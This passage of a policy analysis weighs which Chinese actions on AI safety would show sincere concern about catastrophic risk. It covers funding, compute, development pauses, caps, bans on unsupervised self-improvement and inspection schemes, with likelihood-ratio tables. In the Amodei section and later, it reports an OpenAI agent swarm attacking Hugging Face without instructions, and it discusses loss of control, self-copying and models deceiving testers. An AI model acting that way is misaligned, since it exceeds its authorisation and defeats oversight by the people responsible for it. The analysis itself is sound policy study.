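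In China, safety research can also serve censorship. A method that trains a model to refuse questions about nerve gas can also train it to refuse questions about Tiananmen Square. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample safety questions, partly written by a body that helped draft a national standard. The questions test whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power, and that academic research or public art can be a form of "terrorism and extremism". Contacts close to China's regulators told Graylin that officials still understand safety mainly as security and control of information.

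Suppose a $2 billion safety research programme costs Beijing 2 units and brings in 1 unit of prestige abroad and 2 units of better products and tighter content control. A government that only wanted to improve its position would come out 1 unit ahead, so it would fund the programme just as a government worried about catastrophic risk would.

### What the money would have to buy

Observers could learn more from which subjects China funds than from how much it spends. Research on whether a model deceives its overseers, or on how to stop it helping someone make a pathogen, is less useful to censors than research on refusals in general. Graylin found that companies paid little attention to biological and chemical misuse and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were starting to work on loss of control. Large grants for either subject would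 therefore be a change. Grants for research on loss of control would be stronger evidence of concern, because even a government with no interest in catastrophic risk wants to keep weapons knowledge from terrorists.

Giving safety researchers computing power would be a better sign of concern than giving them money, because China is short of advanced chips. If a company gave them 5 percent of a training cluster, a 90-day run would take about 95 days. If it gave them 20 percent, the run would take more than 112 days, a delay that managers would notice. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin that American chip controls make developers cut corners on safety. The controls are a fair excuse for skipping experiments that require training large models, but a poor one for skipping ordinary tests, which need little computing power.

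Researchers would also need permission to publish unfavorable results. A state laboratory might find that the safeguards on a popular Chinese model fail, or that a method the government has paid for doesn't work. Publishing this would help developers elsewhere, but it might embarrass the government and drive customers away from the model. Officials would show even more concern if they delayed a product because of the finding.

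Beijing could strengthen independent safety research without spending its own money by making it easier for foreign foundations to fund it. Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Foreign foundations can't simply send them grants, because Chinese law requires a foreign nonprofit to register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account. If Beijing exempted research on catastrophic risk from these rules, it would give up some control over researchers, which a government that only wanted to appear concerned would be reluctant to do.

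### Permission to travel

Recent travel restrictions have made it harder for some of the people who know Chinese models best to meet foreign colleagues. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported, citing anonymous sources, that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that some researchers had to hand their passports to their employers.

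The curbs have since widened. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. This is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether it applies to the families of everyone whose travel is restricted.

ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that since 15 September the authorities can stop a citizen from leaving the country for breaking technology trade rules if the breach endangers industrial or technological security. The Cyberspace Administration said the exit rules did not target ordinary people with legitimate reasons to travel.

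The reports of travel limits don't mention safety researchers specifically, and the limits' apparent purpose is to keep know-how in China. A government worried about catastrophic risk might also impose them, because someone who studies how a frontier model fails may know a lot about how to build one. Chinese experts can still publish papers and meet foreigners in China. In July a safety forum in Shanghai featured both Xue Lan and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The travel limits are therefore weak evidence of indifference to catastrophic risk. But they reduce what other countries can learn from Chinese safety research, and they make a Chinese engineer less likely to privately warn a foreign counterpart about a dangerous fault.

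If Beijing let safety staff at DeepSeek and Alibaba travel freely while still restricting their colleagues, it would accept some risk of leaks for the sake of shared research. The last row of the table includes this exception. Each programme in the table has all the features of the ones above it, and the observer again starts 30 percent confident that Beijing is worried.

| Programme | Worried government | Positioning government | Likelihood ratio | Confidence if it happens | Confidence if it doesn't |
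|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion a year for "AI safety" | 65% | 55% | 1.2 | 34% | 25% |
| Most of it for loss of control and biological misuse | 45% | 20% | 2.3 | 49% | 23% |
| A fifth of leading developers' training compute | 25% | 6% | 4.2 | 64% | 25% |
| Freedom to publish failures and travel | 15% | 2% | 7.5 | 76% | 27% |

Beijing has not announced any of these programmes. But state laboratories may be doing work that does not appear in any public budget, so observers should lower their confidence by less than the last column suggests.

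## Slowing or stopping development alone

A government can fund safety research and still build stronger models as fast as it can. If China slowed model development while American companies carried on, it would give up some of its chance to catch up with them. China has little history of holding back while its rivals continue. It stopped nuclear testing in 1996, after the other four recognised nuclear powers had stopped.

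### Four kinds of restraint

A cap would forbid any training run above a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), and its effect would depend on that number. If DeepSeek's planned model of 8 trillion parameters used 3 percent of them for each token, as V4-Pro does, and trained on 40 trillion tokens, the run would take about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A cap of 10<sup>26</sup> would allow that run, but a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> would force DeepSeek to train on about a sixth of the data or build a smaller model. Outsiders could therefore judge how restrictive a cap is by comparing it with what Chinese companies have said they intend to build.

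Under a pause at a stated capability, developers would continue until a model could perform a specified dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without help. They would then train no stronger model until they could control that one. Beijing would have to publish the test beforehand, or a company with technical problems could claim afterwards that it had stopped for safety. Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, warned at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set, according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026). Developers would therefore need to run the test repeatedly during training as well as at the end.

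Beijing could also ban AI that improves itself without supervision. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so the ban would have to specify which decisions a person must still make, such as approving each large training run or any change to a model's goals. The ban would affect existing plans. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Outsiders would probably notice if Zhipu dropped its plan because of a new rule, but they could not easily tell whether an engineer had examined a run before approving it.

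The mildest option is to slow the use of AI in critical systems such as power grids, hospitals and banks while companies go on training models. This would conflict with the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims for AI devices and agents to pass 70 percent adoption by 2027. An exemption for critical systems would therefore be easy to see, but the motive would be hard to interpret. Any cautious engineer might want to wait for a more reliable product. A leadership that cared only about staying in power might also keep AI out of sensitive systems, as the minister of state security has listed a threat to the security of the political regime among six main risks from AI (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

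Outsiders could infer nothing from a few months without a new model, because Chinese developers often take that long between models anyway. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after Kimi K3, and DeepSeek took more than a year to follow V3 with V4.

Anthropic's latest delay shows what a more informative announcement could include. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Faisal reports that Anthropic is using the time to protect its weights better, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Outsiders know how long the delay should last and what it is for. But Amodei disclosed it only after it had begun, and the company has commercial reasons to fix that many security issues. If, before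 the planned start date, Beijing announced that date, the model's name and the condition for resuming, it would be much harder to present an ordinary delay as a safety measure.

### The argument of September 2026

Amodei had started the public dispute on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without halting training. Under his plan, companies would first give evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then coordinate, and finally democratic governments would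 seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. He argued that America could keep its lead under coordinated pacing, which gave Beijing a reason to refuse.

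On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would "only disrupt the process of global AI governance" and serve nobody's interest, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Without saying that the dangers were imaginary, the ministry argued that all parties should promote AI's open and inclusive development together because AI matters to the wellbeing of all humanity.

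Others in China were blunter about the motive they saw. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, said governance should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages, as Chen (2026) reported in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Some Chinese engineers share this distrust. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translated a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own work within a year. Liu wrote that if he held up training, other companies' models would still advance and end his career. He also said he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

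The ministry's dismissal is only weak evidence of indifference, because it was asked about an essay that also called for Washington to restrict China's chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wondered what cooperation on safety could look like on those terms. If a worried government would have rejected the essay with 85 percent probability, and one that was only positioning itself with 95 percent, the rejection would lower an observer's confidence that Beijing is worried from 30 percent to 28 percent. Paul Triolo, an adviser on technology policy, still thought that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. At a defence forum in Beijing that week, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI, according to ABC News' *A global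 AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

Trump rejected a slowdown as well. On 24 September, hours before he received Xi at the White House, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this to mean that Trump would go on opposing guardrails, which is more plausible than the literal reading that he wanted a freeze. Trump was speaking only for himself. Xi said publicly that day that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, but a government can promise that without slowing development.

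By November both governments sounded more worried. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they would create "joint guardrails", jacquesthibs reports. A few days earlier, *Qiushi* had published a warning that Sheehan considers the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Neither government has announced a limit on development.

### Scientists on both sides

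Several prominent Chinese scientists have called for limits on AI development. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A year later in Beijing, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and others signed a statement with Western colleagues that proposed red lines for AI, including that no AI should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". In October 2025, Yao also signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

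Other scientists with official roles disagree. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to determine how fast AI develops, with strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation. But Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. This is close to the red line that Yao and Xue signed, so a ban on unsupervised self-improvement would have some support even among opponents of a general slowdown.

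The scientists' signatures are good evidence of their own concern, but the government gave up nothing when they signed. The signatures do make it harder to argue that China's leadership has never heard the case for restraint.

### What a pause would cost the follower

The gap between Chinese and American models is fairly small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, near the upper end of UK AISI's earlier range. These estimates cover only public models, so the gap between the two countries' strongest internal models could be larger.

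If one side pauses for three months while its rival continues, it loses a three-month lead or doubles a three-month deficit. A six-month pause could leave China nine months behind in general ability and about a year behind in cybersecurity. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi regards AI as a "once-in-a-lifetime chance to reshape the technological balance of power". A leader who believes that would consider even a six-month pause a large sacrifice.

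The real loss might be somewhat smaller. Chinese researchers could keep improving their methods in small experiments during the pause. Afterwards they could train on the outputs of American models released in the meantime. American agencies accuse Chinese developers of abusing this method, known as distillation. Companies that rent chips would also save money, since renting 32,000 Nvidia chips for 90 days at $2 per chip per hour costs about $138 million. Companies that own their chips could use them to serve customers, which Chinese developers also struggle to do.

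A chip shortage also lets a government present a forced delay as a choice. If cancelling an important training run would mean a loss of 6 units and announcing a pause would bring 1 unit of goodwill, a government that only wanted to appear concerned wouldn't pause. But if American export controls had left the company with only a one-in-ten chance of getting the chips for that run, the expected loss would be 0.6 units, and the government would gain a net 0.4 by announcing a pause.

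Washington's tighter chip controls of November may slow Chinese AI, but they also make voluntary restraint by Beijing even harder to recognise. If Beijing announced a pause now, observers would have to ask whether Chinese companies could have carried out the training runs they gave up. A developer could help show that it had the capacity by producing a signed contract for the chips. Beijing could also set the cap below the size of runs that Chinese companies had recently completed, since a chip shortage couldn't explain why they had stopped doing runs of that size.

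### The chips Beijing told companies not to buy

China has taken one step that slowed some of its own developers. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a chip weakened to comply with American export rules. The CAC cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied the allegation, but in August officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported in September that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use domestic chips.

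The pattern continued in 2026 with the H200, a much stronger chip that Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell to China. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officers had orders to block it. Later that month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

Pressure to use domestic chips held back at least one leading developer. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips after the success of R1. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia chips for training, months behind schedule. An observer who knew only that Beijing had discouraged purchases of advanced chips, and that this had delayed a flagship model, might have concluded that China was deliberately slowing down.

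The details suggest that the motives were security and self-reliance. The Financial Times reported that regulators acted on the RTX Pro 6000D after deciding that Chinese chips were as good as those Nvidia could legally sell in China. Orders that would have gone to Nvidia could then support Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Beijing also gained bargaining power, because it could show Washington that China could do without American chips. If these benefits outweighed the lost performance, a government with no interest in catastrophic risk would still come out ahead.

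Beijing's other choices fit this explanation. Chinese companies continued to train on Nvidia hardware abroad, and the state encouraged domestic chipmakers to produce more. A government that wanted slower training would have had reason to limit both. Officials also did not claim that they were trying to reduce the risk of powerful AI. A worried government and a positioning one would be about equally likely to impose the restrictions, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The restrictions may even hinder verification, since an inspection agreement might need location checks on chips, and the CAC has treated such functions as a threat.

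### The restraint that would be hardest to explain

Of these measures, a pause at a stated capability would be the strongest evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. China would be stopping because of a hazard rather than a chip shortage or a trade dispute, and it would hold back its own best model without restraining an American rival. A strict cap would be nearly as strong evidence, though observers would always wonder whether a shortage of chips explained it. A ban on unsupervised self-improvement would be weaker evidence, because the Communist Party likes to keep control of powerful technology anyway and could satisfy the rule on paper by having someone sign a form.

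The table gives rough guesses about what Beijing might do by the end of 2027 if American companies keep developing AI. It starts from 30 percent confidence that Beijing is worried.

| Form of restraint | Worried government | Positioning government | Likelihood ratio | Confidence if it happens | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower use in critical systems | 50% | 40% | 1.3 | 35% | 26% |
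| Formal ban on unsupervised self-improvement | 35% | 20% | 1.8 | 43% | 26% |
| The same ban, enforced against a leading developer | 12% | 2% | 6 | 72% | 28% |
| Cap that stops runs companies could carry out | 6% | 1% | 6 | 72% | 29% |
| Pause of a leading model at a stated capability | 10% | 1% | 10 | 81% | 28% |

The last row assumes that the developer had the chips to continue, that the pause also covered state and military laboratories, and that Beijing lifted it only after safeguards had improved.

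On these figures, the chance of such a pause by the end of 2027 is about 4 percent. The chance of a formal ban on unsupervised self-improvement is about 25 percent, since even Gao would restrict systems that rewrite their own goals. Zhipu's plan for a self-training model would be an early test of whether officials meant to enforce the ban.

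## Why a worried government might still refuse

By the estimates above, nine in ten governments worried about catastrophic AI risk would still not pause a leading model while American companies carried on. A refusal shows only that Beijing expected to lose more than it gained by pausing. A government could reason about a catastrophe as Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher, did on a smaller scale. He kept working because other companies' models would advance anyway. In Zhang's translation, he saw everyone "fixated on destroying themselves" and felt he had no choice but to join in.

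Chinese officials and experts give several reasons for refusing that are compatible with worry. The same reasons are convenient for a government that isn't worried, so an observer needs to know what Beijing would do differently if its reasons were sincere.

### Safety as a tool of containment

Distrust of American motives is the biggest obstacle to cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks between experts from the two countries. Many Chinese analysts ask why they should believe American safety proposals are about shared security when Washington also calls China a rival and keeps tightening its chip controls. Some think the United States seeks guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large.

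On 30 August 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, the commentary account of China's state broadcaster, criticized the "control" that Washington proposed. It called this an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies", according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account wanted all parties to decide together what counts as a security threat and what is merely competition.

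Nine days later, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and a sign of "technological hegemony", and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on it (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

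Distillation is common in China. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry, with official encouragement. It is also legal and widespread elsewhere, though it can breach American companies' terms of use. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

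Whether or not the distillation accusation is true, it could give Beijing a reason to refuse a safety agreement even if it is worried about AI risk. If foreign testers examined a Chinese company's training records to look for dangerous abilities, they might also find evidence of distillation. Xiao notes that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies. A Chinese official would have to assume that anything the testers found could be used in a sanctions case.

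American officials have sometimes encouraged this suspicion. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, who said that without talks Washington would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She was arguing for dialogue, but a Chinese security official could read her remark as a reason to stay away.

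Suppose Beijing would lose 4 units by letting foreign testers examine a leading model, but would gain 1 unit from goodwill and 5 units from lower risk. A worried government would come out 2 units ahead. But if it also saw a 40 percent chance that the findings would lead to sanctions that would do 6 units of harm, it would expect to lose another 2.4 units. That would leave it 0.4 units behind, so it would refuse.

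Fear of containment is a good reason to refuse foreign inspection, but a poor one for leaving Chinese models untested at home, where no American would see the results. The United States or another government could test whether the fear is sincere by proposing inspections by a neutral body, which would examine both countries' models and have no right to pass its findings to sanctions officials. These inspections would probably have to exclude weights, training data and code at first, since Geopolitechs reports that many in China would regard access to them as crossing a red line.

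One Chinese expert, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, has described an arrangement of this kind. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a Concordia AI newsletter from May 2026, she said China would not accept compliance frameworks that the United States defined alone, but she favoured a mutual exchange of incident reports and testing methods.

If a worried government would refuse an American-drafted scheme 80 percent of the time, and one that professes worry only to position itself would refuse it 95 percent of the time, a refusal lowers an observer's confidence that Beijing is worried from 30 percent to 27. For a neutral scheme, the refusal rates might be 35 and 75 percent, and a refusal would lower that confidence from 30 percent to 17.

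### Washington first

Yuyuan Tantian also said that before any "substantive" talks, the United States had to prove that its own AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Some Chinese experts have made a similar argument in private, telling their American counterparts that a country truly worried about frontier AI would regulate its own companies before racing ahead, and that Washington still lacks a basic federal framework. The Americans replied that California has a frontier AI law, SB 53, and that existing consumer protection rules also apply.

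The argument has some force, because American companies have the strongest models and so are likely to create the greatest dangers. But a government positioning itself for advantage would also want its rival regulated first. China's own companies don't set a high standard either. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Concordia's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. The condition also proved flexible, since the two governments held talks on AI about three weeks after the post, while American safety reviews were still voluntary.

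The US government has given up little more than China's. Under a June 2026 executive order, it asks developers, who may decline, for up to 30 days of access to certain models before release so that security agencies can secretly test the models' cyber abilities. The tests would give the National Security Agency an early look at new ways to break into computers, which even a government indifferent to catastrophic risk would want.

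Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the White House pushed out the new head of CAISI, the main American testing centre, four days into the job because he had once worked at Anthropic. Officials then reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. The June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models cost an American company business, but, like a Chinese export ban, it also kept technology from rivals. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

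Some people in Washington may be worried despite this. American officials cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down, much as Chinese experts cite American racing.

Beijing could show that it is serious about its demand for American rules by specifying which rules would satisfy it and what it would do in return. If Congress then required outside audits of frontier models, the demand would look sincere if China introduced its own audits within a year, but like an excuse if Beijing replied with a new condition.

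### Letting the Americans find the dangers

Chinese experts told Webster that American companies would probably encounter new dangers first, which would be an advantage of being slightly behind. Chinese officials may think they can watch for trouble in the United States and block the next Chinese release if necessary. Webster adds that they could also learn from the American response, and might then let open releases continue with a specific fix.

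A government that takes the danger very seriously can still be rational to wait. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. It would lose 4 units of value by stopping, and avoiding the harm would be worth 10. If Beijing stops now, it gains 5 units on average and loses 4, for a net gain of 1. If it waits, it stops only if an American accident reveals the danger in time, and then it gains 10 units minus the 4-unit loss, or 6. If dangerous models were certain to produce a timely warning, waiting would be worth half of 6, or 3 units. If the chance of that warning is *w*, waiting is worth 3*w*, which is better than stopping now whenever *w* is above one in three.

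A timely warning is probably less likely than Chinese officials might hope. The lag is only about three to seven months, and Chinese rules can take longer to write. The measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, more than eight months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Phoning a company is much faster, but it works only if officials already know what to ask for. American companies might also hide an accident, which is one reason for Beijing to want the new incident channel to work.

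Some dangers could also appear in China first. The leading American companies mostly keep their model weights private, so if criminals cause a disaster by removing a strong model's safeguards, the model may well be Chinese. A serious accident in the United States could also spread to China quickly, as American experts told the Chinese participants in the unofficial talks.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain them, according to Xiao. Chinese officials could have taken this as a warning that agents are dangerous, as evidence that open models are useful for defence, or both. Since then, the Chinese government has issued warnings about loss of control that do not bind developers, and its draft export rules would still let companies publish model weights almost automatically.

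A worried government that had chosen to wait would use the time to prepare. It would decide which abilities would make it stop a model, give one office the power to do so within days, and rehearse. Beijing could do all of this without slowing any company. Observers should doubt that it was ever watching for a serious American AI accident if it hasn't made these preparations by the time the next one happens.

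### Who in Beijing could agree

A government can also fail to act because the people who understand a danger can't give orders. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries. In China, many bodies have some authority over AI, but none both specialises in assessing frontier models and has authority across the fields those models affect.

| Body | Main role in AI | What it could do about a dangerous model |
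|---|---|---|
| CAC | Online content, data security, registration of chatbots | Refuse to register a public service |
| Industry ministry | Industrial policy and technical standards | Write tests |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Planning, investment and data centres | Steer computing power away from a developer |
| Science ministry | Research policy and funding | Pay for safety research |
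| Commerce ministry (MOFCOM) | Export controls and trade | Refuse an export licence |
| Foreign ministry | International negotiations | Negotiate limits for others to enforce |
| Ministries of state security and public security | Intelligence, cybercrime and network protection | Investigate misuse |
| People's Liberation Army | Military AI | Restrict its own systems |

Senior leaders also divide responsibility for AI. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, influences the CAC through the Party commission above it. Ding Xuexiang oversees science and economic planning, Zhang Guoqing oversees industry, and He Lifeng handles trade talks with the United States. The experts who know most about frontier risk, such as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, have no formal negotiating authority.

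This division helps explain why the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved so little. The Carnegie Endowment says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society instead says diplomats and security generalists staffed both sides. Either way, the Chinese delegates could not have committed the ministries that regulate AI companies.

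The division of authority is only a partly convincing excuse for inaction. The same bureaucracy has stopped companies from buying Nvidia chips, restricted engineers' travel and drafted export rules for 40 technologies. It can forbid things quickly when the leadership wants it to, but it would have more trouble with a measure that requires skilled judgement, such as deciding whether a model can deceive its testers.

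Beijing could fix much of this by giving one body the staff to test frontier models and the power to block their release. The ministries that gave up some influence would lose the most. If Beijing says it lacks the capacity to act but goes years without building it, lack of interest becomes the more likely explanation. Beijing's choice of delegates to the next round of talks would be an earlier clue. Asia Society suggests watching for Zeng Yi, though his presence would be more informative if someone from a ministry that can block a release came with him.

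### A different list of dangers

Chinese officials may be worried about AI, but mainly about issues other than catastrophic risk. In the unofficial talks that Geopolitechs describes, the Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risk and agents that escape control. Chinese policymakers and industry figures were more concerned with chip restrictions, content rules, model registration and copyright.

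Cyber attacks and dependence on foreign technology also rank high among China's concerns. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials who fear an attack using Anthropic's Mythos model also ask why the company won't let China use it for normal purposes. Xiao mentions another case, in which China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally.

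China's ranking of AI risks may be changing. Thorbecke reports Concordia's view that Chinese concern has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do as agents have spread. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. Officials already fear such crises, so they may find this warning more persuasive than talk of a rogue machine.

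A government that prioritizes defending against cyber attacks can still be worried about catastrophic risk, since an attack on hospitals and power grids could cause mass harm. But China would want to protect its own networks from Mythos even if it weren't worried about catastrophic risk. If Beijing also restrained Chinese models that could do similar damage abroad, that would be better evidence of concern.

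An observer can test whether different priorities explain a refusal by looking at how Beijing responds to proposals on the dangers it ranks highest. If it accepted mutual testing for cyber abilities but refused tests for deception or self-copying, it would probably be much more worried about misuse than about loss of control. If it refused both kinds of test even though the terms were fair, different priorities would not explain the refusal.

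### Worried scientists are not the leadership

Observers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that the leadership shares a concern because some Chinese people express it. The MIRI memo lists statements by the Chinese government and by "prominent figures" together as promising signals. Concordia AI is more careful. Its newsletter says that the expert views it summarises do not reflect official policy, though they help to shape the debate.

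Senior scientists would probably speak out whether or not the leadership agreed, as long as it tolerated their statements. If the chance of such statements is 90 percent under a worried leadership and 80 percent under one that is only posturing, they raise an observer's confidence that the leadership is worried only from 30 percent to about 33 percent. More signatures from the same small circle would hardly change that estimate.

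Hostile statements need the same caution. Bloomberg notes that officials often use Yuyuan Tantian to signal policy thinking, but an angry post there is not a decision by Xi. One ministry also can't speak for the whole state. The Ministry of State Security may sincerely fear AI-driven cyber attacks while the industry ministry wants faster adoption, and a foreigner who meets officials from only one of them will get a misleading impression.

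In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua. This shows that the warnings have reached him, but he gave up nothing by repeating them.

Disputes between ministries would reveal more about the leadership's own view. If the CAC wanted to hold back a model for safety reasons and the industry ministry wanted it released, someone above both would have to decide. Outsiders rarely see such disputes, but they could see the result if a leading company announced a release date and the CAC stopped the launch despite the industry ministry's known objections.

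## Ranking the actions by what they would show and how likely they are

Several analysts have said what would persuade them that Beijing is serious about catastrophic AI risk, or have asked it to take particular measures. Most of their requests are for domestic measures.

In 2024 Sheehan suggested watching whether China gave more power to institutions that work on frontier safety, and whether regulators began to require the tests that Chinese laboratories already ran. He thought creating a body like the British and American AI safety institutes would be an even stronger signal. He was more cautious about China's signature on the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, because the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories and China had good reason to keep its place in international discussions.

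China has gone only part of the way by these standards. In July 2024, Party leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, and many observers expected an institute that would test models. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) followed, but AI Frontiers describes it as more of an engagement platform. According to AI Frontiers, a larger role for the association inside China would be stronger evidence that the leadership is focused on frontier risks. Another indicator it lists is whether Chinese companies keep the safety commitments they have signed.

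*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says Chinese companies should test new frontier models for dangerous abilities before deploying them, and follow published safety policies. It argues that Beijing already has the tools to require such policies. According to the essay, DeepSeek documented no safety testing before it released the weights of its V3.2 model. DeepSeek may still have tested the model, since Lee cites a report that the company tests for frontier risks without publishing the results.

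Outsiders can at least count what companies publish. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, nine of which had results at or before launch. Many of the 857 are probably old or minor models, so the share may be higher for recent flagships. If Beijing required developers to publish results before launch, anyone could see whether more models had them.

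The sceptics set fewer explicit tests. Lee thinks the main debate in China is between control and speed, and she asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI. She says the people in China who work on frontier risk have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. If one of these people gained the power to stop a model, that would count against her view. Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, would watch whether Xi's July speech leads to faster technical safety research or to tighter control of the industry.

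Hopeful observers tend to cite statements as evidence of China's concern. Of the 12 entries in the July 2026 version of MIRI's memo, 11 are statements or signatures and the other is the founding of CnAISDA. Thorbecke wants something more practical from the talks between Washington and Beijing, with each government learning enough about the other's fears and safeguards that suspicion stops being an excuse for recklessness. Xiao, who is in Beijing, wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly. China could also quickly publish a clear agenda for the talks, which Xiao points out it has not yet done.

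Sheehan, AI Frontiers and the LessWrong essay agree most clearly on testing within China for dangerous AI abilities, preferably backed by some authority. Neither Sheehan nor AI Frontiers asks China to stop AI development on its own. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, gives a good reason not to ask for this, which is that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

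### Weak and strong versions

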